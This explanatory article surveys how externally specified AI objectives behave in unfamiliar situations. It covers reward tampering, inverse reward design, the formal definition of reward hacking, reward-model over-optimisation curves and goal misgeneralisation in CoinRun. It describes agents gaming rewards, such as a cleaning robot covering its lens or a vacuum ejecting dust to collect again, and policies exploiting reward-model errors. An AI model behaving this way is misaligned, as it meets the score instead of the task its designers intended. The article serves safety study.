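# How externally specified objectives behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether tying them to a learned world model helps

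## Objectives, world models and unfamiliar situations

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule for scoring what a system does or brings about. Engineers use the rule in training, where an algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, or in planning, where a program searches for the actions with the best predicted score. For a board game the rule is short and complete, because a win counts as a win in every position. For most tasks outside games, the designer starts with an informal aim, writes or trains a scoring rule to approximate it, and checks the result in the situations at hand. The system later encounters situations that nobody checked, and its behaviour there depends on more than the rule.

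Most objectives come from outside the system they guide. For example, a program counts points, a sensor registers an event, or a person or another AI system grades an answer. Some researchers propose tying the objective to the system's own learned model of the world instead. They hope that a robot aiming for a certain state of a room will behave more sensibly in unfamiliar situations than one aiming for a certain sensor reading. Evaluating this proposal requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward.

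### Reward, return and policy

An agent is a program that acts repeatedly on an environment, such as a robot in a building or a player in a video game. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and a reward function $R$ gives a number $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions; today it is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time $t$ as the sum of the rewards from then on, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

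$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so an agent gains by finishing sooner. The environment or the policy can be random, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average of $G_t$ over everything that might happen under $\pi$. Planning researchers often describe the objective as a cost to minimise. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that changing the sign turns one problem into the other.

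These formulas don't specify what $R$ should be, so the user has to supply it. The standard theory assumes that the user can choose $R$ so that completing the task gives the highest return. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

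### World models and latent variables

An agent seldom has access to the full state. It receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, which may be noisy and shows only part of the world. For a robot in a maze, doors in several different places can produce the same image. To act well, the agent needs a running summary of what it has seen and done, called a belief state. This can be a probability distribution over possible states of the world or the internal activity of a neural network with memory. A latent variable is a quantity that the belief state represents but no sensor measures directly, such as whether a room is clean, as opposed to how it looks on camera.

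A world model is the part of a system that predicts what happens next, including after the system's own actions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the term exactly for environments that the agent observes fully. If $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a world model is any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error stays within a fixed bound, $|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$.

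In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns a model of its environment, then uses it to look ahead or to work out a policy. Model-free methods instead adjust the policy, or estimates of the return each action will bring, directly from experience. "Model-free" describes only the training method, so a network trained this way may still contain a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, with a failure rate close enough to the best possible, then its policy alone determines an approximate model of the environment. Their proof covers finite environments whose rules never change. The model's relative error can be very large for improbable transitions, so an agent can be competent by this standard without having learned them.

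Improbable events become important when a system leaves the conditions in which it learned. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write $p_0$ for the training distribution, meaning the range of situations in training and how often each occurs, and $p^*$ for the distribution the system meets in use. A difference between the two is a distribution shift, and a situation unlike those in training is out of distribution. Systems often fail in such situations without any sign of it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which do very badly on noisy ones but remain highly confident in their answers. Some remedies assume that the inputs change but the relation between input and correct output does not. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable.

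### What the objective takes as input

A reward function can score the true state of the world, the latest observation, the whole history of observations and actions, or the agent's belief state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that for a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and any obstacles. A designer can write a reward function on that state in a simulator, where the program records those positions. A real house has no such record, so the designer has to score something else.

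An external objective is one that code, a sensor, a grader or a frozen classifier computes without using the agent's learned world model. A model-based objective scores latent variables in that model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) developed this idea for agents that must learn their model from experience. Both kinds of objective depend on human choices. For example, an engineer might choose to count dirt-coloured pixels, or might decide that a certain quantity inside a trained network represents dirt.

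An agent that uses model-based reinforcement learning can still pursue an external objective. For example, a robot might accurately predict its next hundred camera images and choose the actions that lead to images in which a fixed program finds no dirt. There are also intermediate cases. An engineer may write a fixed objective, such as minimizing the distance between a robot arm and its target, and apply it to positions that a learned model predicts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses PlaNet, an agent from 2018, as an illustration. PlaNet has three learned parts: a representation of the current latent state, a transition model and a reward model. At each step it generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that the reward model estimates along the way. The reward model takes latent states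 as input, but it learns from rewards that the environment supplies.

For a robot that cleans offices, the options look like this:

| What the objective scores | Version for the cleaning robot | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Latest camera image | Full marks if the image shows no dirt | External |
| All images and actions so far | Full marks if the last complete tour of the room, lens uncovered, showed no dirt | External |
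| Predicted latent state, through a fixed formula | Engineer's cost on the predicted positions of rubbish | Intermediate |
| Predicted latent state, through a learned reward model | Reward model fitted to an inspector's past marks | Intermediate |
| Latent variable for dirt in the room | Probability that the room is clean | Model-based |

### The cleaning robot and the covered lens

Amodei and colleagues invented the robot to illustrate several kinds of accident. They point out that if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes and never clean anything. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells the story with the robot knocking a towel over itself.

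As a made-up example, suppose that cleaning the room takes 20 time steps, with dirt in view until the work is done, that covering the lens takes one step, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. The camera objective gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the image shows no dirt. If the robot cleans, rewards start at step 20 and the return is $0.99^{20}/(1-0.99)$, or about 82. If it covers the lens, rewards start at step 1 and the return is 99. Covering the lens is therefore the best plan available, and a better planner will find it more reliably.

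At each step, the room objective gives a reward equal to the probability, according to the robot's belief state, that the room contains no dirt. Covering the lens changes the image but does not remove the dirt. An accurate world model predicts this, so the probability of a clean room stays near zero, and so does the return from covering the lens. Cleaning still has a return of about 82. The two robots can have the same body, search procedure and world model and still act differently because their objectives score different things.

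Having an agent score the predicted outcomes of its plans with its current evaluation function is a well-known safeguard, but it does not help with the camera objective. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with one that seeks a high output from a reward button. The button-driven agent has a reason to seize the button. The other does not, because its current function assigns no value to seizing it. But a function that looks for dirt in images still gives full marks to a predicted black image, so the safeguard protects the function from manipulation but not its input.

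The case for the room objective depends on choosing the right variable. A learned model's variables are not labelled, so engineers may pick a quantity that rose and fell with the dirt in the room throughout training and discover later that it tracks dirt in the camera's view. That quantity drops to zero when the lens goes dark, so the model-based robot also ends up under the towel. Everitt and colleagues state two conditions for rewards on belief states. The reward function must read the belief state correctly, and the belief state must represent progress on the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the dirt only if some later observation could reveal it. They illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds on its lens and take them off again. Real diamonds affect the images the agent receives after it removes the pictures,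 so training encourages the model to remember them. This is an argument about incentives in a toy world, and they do not confirm it with a trained agent.

The camera objective could in principle avoid this failure too. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward function on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. For example, a rule that used the whole history could detect when the lens went dark and withhold reward from then on. They add that such a function is often prohibitively hard to use because it involves complicated long-term dependencies. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state holds no information beyond the history it summarises. The advantage of the model-based objective is therefore that the world model has already turned a long record of images into an estimate of where the dirt is.

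### Where generalisation can fail

The robot covers its lens because the objective gives the wrong value to a new situation. A rule that scores images gives a number to every possible image, including black ones, whether or not anyone thought about that number. Better learning does not help, and strong optimisation makes the failure worse. A proxy is a quantity that normally goes along with the goal, and Demski and Garrabrant use the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which it does. In ordinary use, an image without dirt was good evidence of a clean room, but the robot's own search led it to a black image, which was not.

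A policy can learn the wrong goal even when every reward in training was right. Suppose an inspector marks a cleaning robot's work and never makes a mistake, but in all the training offices the dirt lay under desks. A policy that seeks out dirt and a policy that scrubs under desks earn identical rewards. After training, a policy of this kind usually runs without the reward function, so the inspector's marks no longer affect it. In a canteen with mud by the door, the desk-scrubbing robot polishes the clean floor under the tables. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the system competently advances a goal other than the intended one, as in the CoinRun experiment with agents in a simple video game. They distinguish it from capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent, such as a robot that skids on the canteen's wet tiles and falls over.

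The world model's predictions can also be wrong. For example, a robot might plan with the right variable but use a model learned from videos in which dirt swept under a rug never reappeared. The model predicts that sweeping dirt under the rug removes it from the room. The objective correctly gives a clean room a high score, so the planner chooses to sweep the dirt under the rug. Researchers call this model exploitation, where a plan scores well because the model wrongly predicts its outcome.

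Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralisation. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The older classification by Amodei and colleagues makes this hard to see. It separates wrong objectives from correct objectives that would lead to correct behaviour if the system had perfect beliefs. The desk-scrubbing robot fits neither category, because its reward was correct and it could know exactly where the mud is and still go to the tables.

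### What "predictable" means

Predictability is easy to confuse with good performance. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a study of the terms experts use about trust in autonomous systems, ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" It separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the term more broadly, for the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety, in anything from a single system to a society of users and machines.

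A narrower meaning of "predictable" is more useful for comparing objectives. A system is predictable if someone who knows its objective and its training can say in advance what it will do in a new situation. By this standard, the robot with the camera objective may be fairly predictable. Anyone who knows its one-line rule and knows that it plans ahead and has a towel within reach can foresee that it will cover the lens. The robot with the faultless inspector is harder to predict, because the inspector's marks alone do not show whether the robot learned to seek dirt or desks. The forecaster has to study the training offices and guess which regularity the network learned.

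To predict behaviour under the room objective, a forecaster needs to know what the chosen variable tracks and what the world model predicts, and nobody wrote down either. But the forecaster can examine the world model. Richens and colleagues list predicting an agent's behaviour in safety-critical settings among the benefits of direct access to its world model. An engineer can feed the model a plan that ends with a towel over the lens, read off the predicted value of the dirt variable, and learn before the robot moves whether the plan would score well. The answer is only as good as the model's prediction, and the situation may never have appeared in training.

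## What a reward function says about situations its designer did not foresee

Any reward function, like the cleaning robot's camera rule, assigns rewards even to inputs that nobody considered. Its designer checks some of the rewards, usually by running the system in a few environments and watching what it does, but a planner uses the unchecked ones in the same way.

Suppose a robot crosses a map made of squares, and its reward for entering a square depends on the terrain:

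$$R(s) = w_{\text{target}}\,\phi_{\text{target}}(s) + w_{\text{dirt}}\,\phi_{\text{dirt}}(s) + w_{\text{grass}}\,\phi_{\text{grass}}(s) + w_{\text{lava}}\,\phi_{\text{lava}}(s)$$

Each feature $\phi$ equals 1 on squares of one terrain type and 0 elsewhere, and its weight $w$ sets the reward for that terrain. If the training maps contain no lava, $\phi_{\text{lava}}$ is 0 on every square the designer sees, so lava weights of −100, 0 and +100 all produce the same rewards there. On the first map with lava, these weights lead to very different routes. A designer who forgets about lava effectively gives it a weight of 0. If dirt and grass carry small penalties to make the robot hurry, lava squares then have a higher reward than either.

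Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If two sensors both detect target squares correctly throughout training, the reward from them is $(w_1 + w_2)\,\phi_{\text{target}}$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. The weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) therefore give the same reward until the sensors disagree, and more training on the same kind of map does not separate them. A neural network that computes rewards has the same ambiguity with millions of weights, and nobody can list the features that never varied in its training data.

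### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a robot should treat the written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain environments in mind, so it is good evidence about choices that came up in those environments but poor evidence about anything else. They compare this to conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that some are not, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

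In their model, the designer has true weights $w^*$ and writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. A robot with the proxy would follow a path $\xi$ with probability $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along that path. The central assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, judged by the true reward:

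$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at this. At $\beta = 0$ the designer picks a proxy at random, and at high values the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $w$ for the true weights:

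$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is impractical because each proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample a limited number of proxies or use a substitute from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. With the substitute, the robot computes how it would behave under the proxy in training, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations.

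In the main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Because the training maps contain no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every proxy, and the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava after training as before. It does learn about dirt and grass, because their relative weights affected its route in training.

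The robot then needs a way to act on this uncertainty. As a made-up example, suppose the target is worth 10 and each dirt square costs 1. The straight route crosses two dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses seven dirt squares. The written reward omits lava, and the robot considers three lava weights equally likely:

| Lava weight | Return of straight route | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|
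| −10 | −12 | 3 |
| 0 (as written) | 8 | 3 |
| +10 | 28 | 3 |
| Average of the three | 8 | 3 |
| Worst of the three | −12 | 3 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally goes through the lava. A robot that maximises the average return does too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning with the average weights, which discards the uncertainty. Their planner instead samples a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst case:

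$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

This robot takes the detour. They also tried finding the worst case separately at each time step, which is more cautious, and found it substantially more robust. They think this is because a small sample may not contain any single set of weights that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning requires an arbitrary choice of reference point, which average-case planning does not. Adding a constant to every feature can change which path has the best worst case, though not which has the highest average return, so a worst-case planner needs a reference point with a fixed value. Of the options Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average feature counts from training worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually take a path like those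 in training, and they expect the right choice to depend on the problem.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on small grid maps and recorded how often the robot entered lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, inverse reward design let it reliably avoid the lava. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about whether a square was a target or grass. A robot that took the reward function literally might head for such a square if it was close. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors confirmed, because a reward function relying on either sensor would have explained the engineer's choice equally well.

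A harder version replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the engineer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares, the method avoided lava about as well as before. When she instead trained a classifier to recognise those three terrains and attached rewards to its output, every method did worse. The classifier had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, and it often labelled at least one as a target. Of the four settings, this one is the closest to an external objective with a frozen classifier, and the method is weakest in it.

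The results come from toy maps with linear rewards. The method's caution also has a drawback, since the robot in the table above takes the detour even if the unknown squares are gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask the designer when its uncertainty matters. They also note that the prior must include something close to the true reward, and that their model does not allow for designers who make systematic mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) loosens the restriction to linear rewards, since it requires only a prior over true reward functions and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. A more basic limit is that lava must differ from dirt in some feature, or the robot will confidently treat lava as dirt.

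### When a proxy can conflict with the true reward

Inverse reward design tries to infer the intended reward from a flawed proxy. A designer might instead hope to write a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. If the two do conflict, the result can be reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy while doing badly by the intended goal. A standard example is a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment contains a bug or loophole. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment, although many cases are somewhere in between.

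Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. This definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy can give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ.

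Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on the proxy is at least as good for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is harmless here only when together they are worth no more than each room it includes.

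Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Consider three policies:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return (kitchen omitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two columns never rank these policies in opposite orders. That changes if we add a policy that cleans everything with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. Its true return is 0.3 and its proxy return is 0.2. Switching to it from cleaning only the kitchen raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.2 but cuts the true return from 1 to 0.3.

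Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on that set must rank all its policies identically. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The policies that give every action some positive probability form an open set, so the theorem covers the set of all policies.

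The proof is easiest to follow when the robot may toss a coin at the start and then stick to one policy. Mixtures of the best and worst policies form a scale from the lowest return to the highest, and each reward function places every other policy somewhere on it. In the example, cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up the scale by the true reward and at the bottom by the proxy. Any mixture between those two points is worse than the kitchen policy by the true reward but better by the proxy. The two reward functions avoid such conflicts only if they place every policy at the same point on the scale, in which case they rank all policies identically.

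Skalse and colleagues consider policies that choose actions based only on the current state. The return of such a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these discounted counts, and each reward function as a direction in which returns rise. If two reward functions have different directions, there is always a small change in policy that raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

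Considering only good policies does not help, because the policies whose returns are within some fixed distance of the best also contain an open set. So do the policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic. A finite set of policies does allow exceptions, such as the proxy that omits the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues stated that, on any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy with a different ranking.

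*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly extends the theory to model exploitation, found that this statement also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. Suppose the only options are to clean everything, to do nothing, or to toss a fair coin between the two. The coin's return is halfway between the others under any reward function, so a proxy that ties the coin with doing nothing must tie all three. Every other proxy either keeps the original order or reverses it. This small correction leaves the main theorem intact.

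The theorem concerns hackability, which Skalse and colleagues stress is far from a guarantee of hacking. A pair is hackable if some sequence of policy improvements could exploit it. This definition counts tiny conflicts and conflicts between policies that training would never reach, and it does not measure the damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose judging damage against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, and against an outcome unrelated to human preferences.

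The theorem means that a designer can't call a proxy safe under any amount of optimisation just because it simplifies the true reward. An argument for its safety has to appeal to limits on the policies or on the optimisation. This also applies to model-based objectives, at least in finite environments where the objective amounts to a reward on states and actions, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the reward comes from a camera or from a latent variable.

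### Why optimisation selects a reward model's errors

For tasks such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down even a rough reward function, so developers train one. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. A language model with an extra output then learns to give each response a score $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

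$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which produces a reward model. Developers then use its scores to train a policy by reinforcement learning, or to select the best of $N$ generated responses (best-of-$N$ sampling). Once frozen, a reward model is an external objective like any other, and it will score any text.

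A reward model's scores contain errors, and choosing the highest-scoring response tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose $N$ responses are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring response is then the one with the largest error, which averages about 1.5 standard deviations for $N = 10$ and about 3.2 for $N = 1{,}000$. This error grows because the maximum is taken over more responses, even though the reward model is just as accurate on a typical one.

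If the responses also differ in quality, the search selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score $\hat X = X + Z$, where the quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal with mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, quality makes up half of the winner's score on average. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 10 candidates has an average score of about 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 has an average score of about 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. In this simple case, more optimisation widens the gap between score and quality, but average quality always rises.

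Searching harder does harm only under further conditions, such as when the reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 responses resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other ten are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The largest error among the ordinary responses still averages 3.2, but the largest among the unusual ones averages 7.7. If all the responses are equally good, the search will usually select an unusual one, even though these make up only 1% of the total. If unusual responses also tend to be worse, searching harder lowers the quality of the response it selects. The reward model could still look accurate on a random sample of responses.

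### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

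They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the optimised policy's responses. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

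The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. In both cases the gold reward rises and then falls while the proxy score continues to climb. For best-of-$n$ the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than before optimisation.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the initial gain in gold reward, $\alpha$, is smaller than the rise in the proxy score because of selection on ordinary noise. They attribute the later decline, $\beta$, mostly to responses that fall outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might learn to favour length even where it adds nothing. They had seen optimised policies produce very long answers in other experiments. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training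 data generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. But the formula predicts an average score, so someone who knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ still does not know what the over-optimised responses will look like. The set-up also leaves out differences between the gold reward and what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws could fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

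Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted their results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

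Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

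$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The reasoning is similar to that for best-of-$N$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the best possible result is to pick the best of those. The bound grows very slowly with data. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%. The bound also suggests how far to optimise, since a KL divergence much above $\log(pM)$ cannot raise it and risks over-optimisation.

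Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It describes the gain that the data can support, and it levels off where the 2022 curves turn down. A developer could use it to decide when to stop, but not to estimate the damage from continuing past that point.

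### How accurate reward models are outside their training data

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with half credit for ties. A reward model can score well on this test and still fail consistently on a particular group of prompts. The new comparisons can also be very similar to the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the responses that the optimised policy produces. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) treats the mismatch between these two distributions as a separate source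 of error in its theory. The mismatch arises because the preference data come from earlier policies while training optimises the current one.

Public benchmarks have only recently begun to test this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares itself with eight earlier tests and lists only one as using unseen prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both RewardBench 2 and its predecessor, RewardBench, for the same judges, which are language models that grade responses against written criteria. A judge based on a 35-billion-parameter model averaged 90.3% on RewardBench and 75.8% on RewardBench 2, and a smaller judge fell from 74.3% to 47.6%.

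Part of that drop comes from the format. The judge chooses between two responses on the older test and among four on the newer one, so guessing scores 50% and 25% respectively. If results are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, the larger judge drops from about 81% to 68% and the smaller one from about 49% to 30%. These declines are still substantial, but RewardBench 2 was also designed to be harder, so it isn't clear how much of them is due to unfamiliar prompts.

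Accuracy does not always fall on unfamiliar data. On a task about physical plausibility and deformed objects, the reward model for generated video in *SoliReward* (2025) was 78.5% accurate on held-out data from its own domain and 80.1% accurate on data from outside it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied value models, which estimate the reward still to come rather than the quality of a finished response. A value model that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate was slightly more accurate than a conventional one on familiar problems. On the competition mathematics set AIME24, which was further from the training data, its squared error was less than half that of the conventional model.

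These scores come from fixed collections of examples, which are a less demanding test than optimising a policy against the reward model. A reward model that ranks 80% of the pairs in an unfamiliar collection correctly may still make its worst errors on responses the collection doesn't include. Training can lead the policy to those responses, because the reward model gives them high scores.

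## How trained agents come to pursue the wrong goal in new environments

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. A program generated 100,000 training levels with different layouts, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agents reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

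Like the faultless inspector's marks, the rewards in training fitted two goals equally well, in this case "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end". The reward function was correct even in the new levels, since it would have given 10 for the coin wherever it was. The designer had not forgotten a feature, as in the lava example, and there was no reward model with errors to exploit. Unlike in reward hacking, the agents scored badly in the new levels on the same reward they were trained on.

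### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward that an agent appears to optimise in a new environment its behavioural objective. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise something else. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, which is a record of states and actions. The system may be an agent, which acts so as to score well on some reward function $R$. Or it may be a device, which follows a fixed rule $d$ from observations to actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

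$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. A rule tailored to one trajectory may fit it perfectly, but because there are very many such rules, each has a tiny prior and adds little to the sum. By this definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralised if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate objective.

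They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using scripted movements in place of a trained network. The candidate objectives were to reach a particular square or to reach the goal wherever it was. A device could see only what kind of square lay directly ahead. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation:

| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
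|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four as intended, identifying the second as goal misgeneralisation and the third as capability misgeneralisation. Langosco's team acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define. For the video games, they instead proposed a plausible behavioural objective and compared it with what the agent did.

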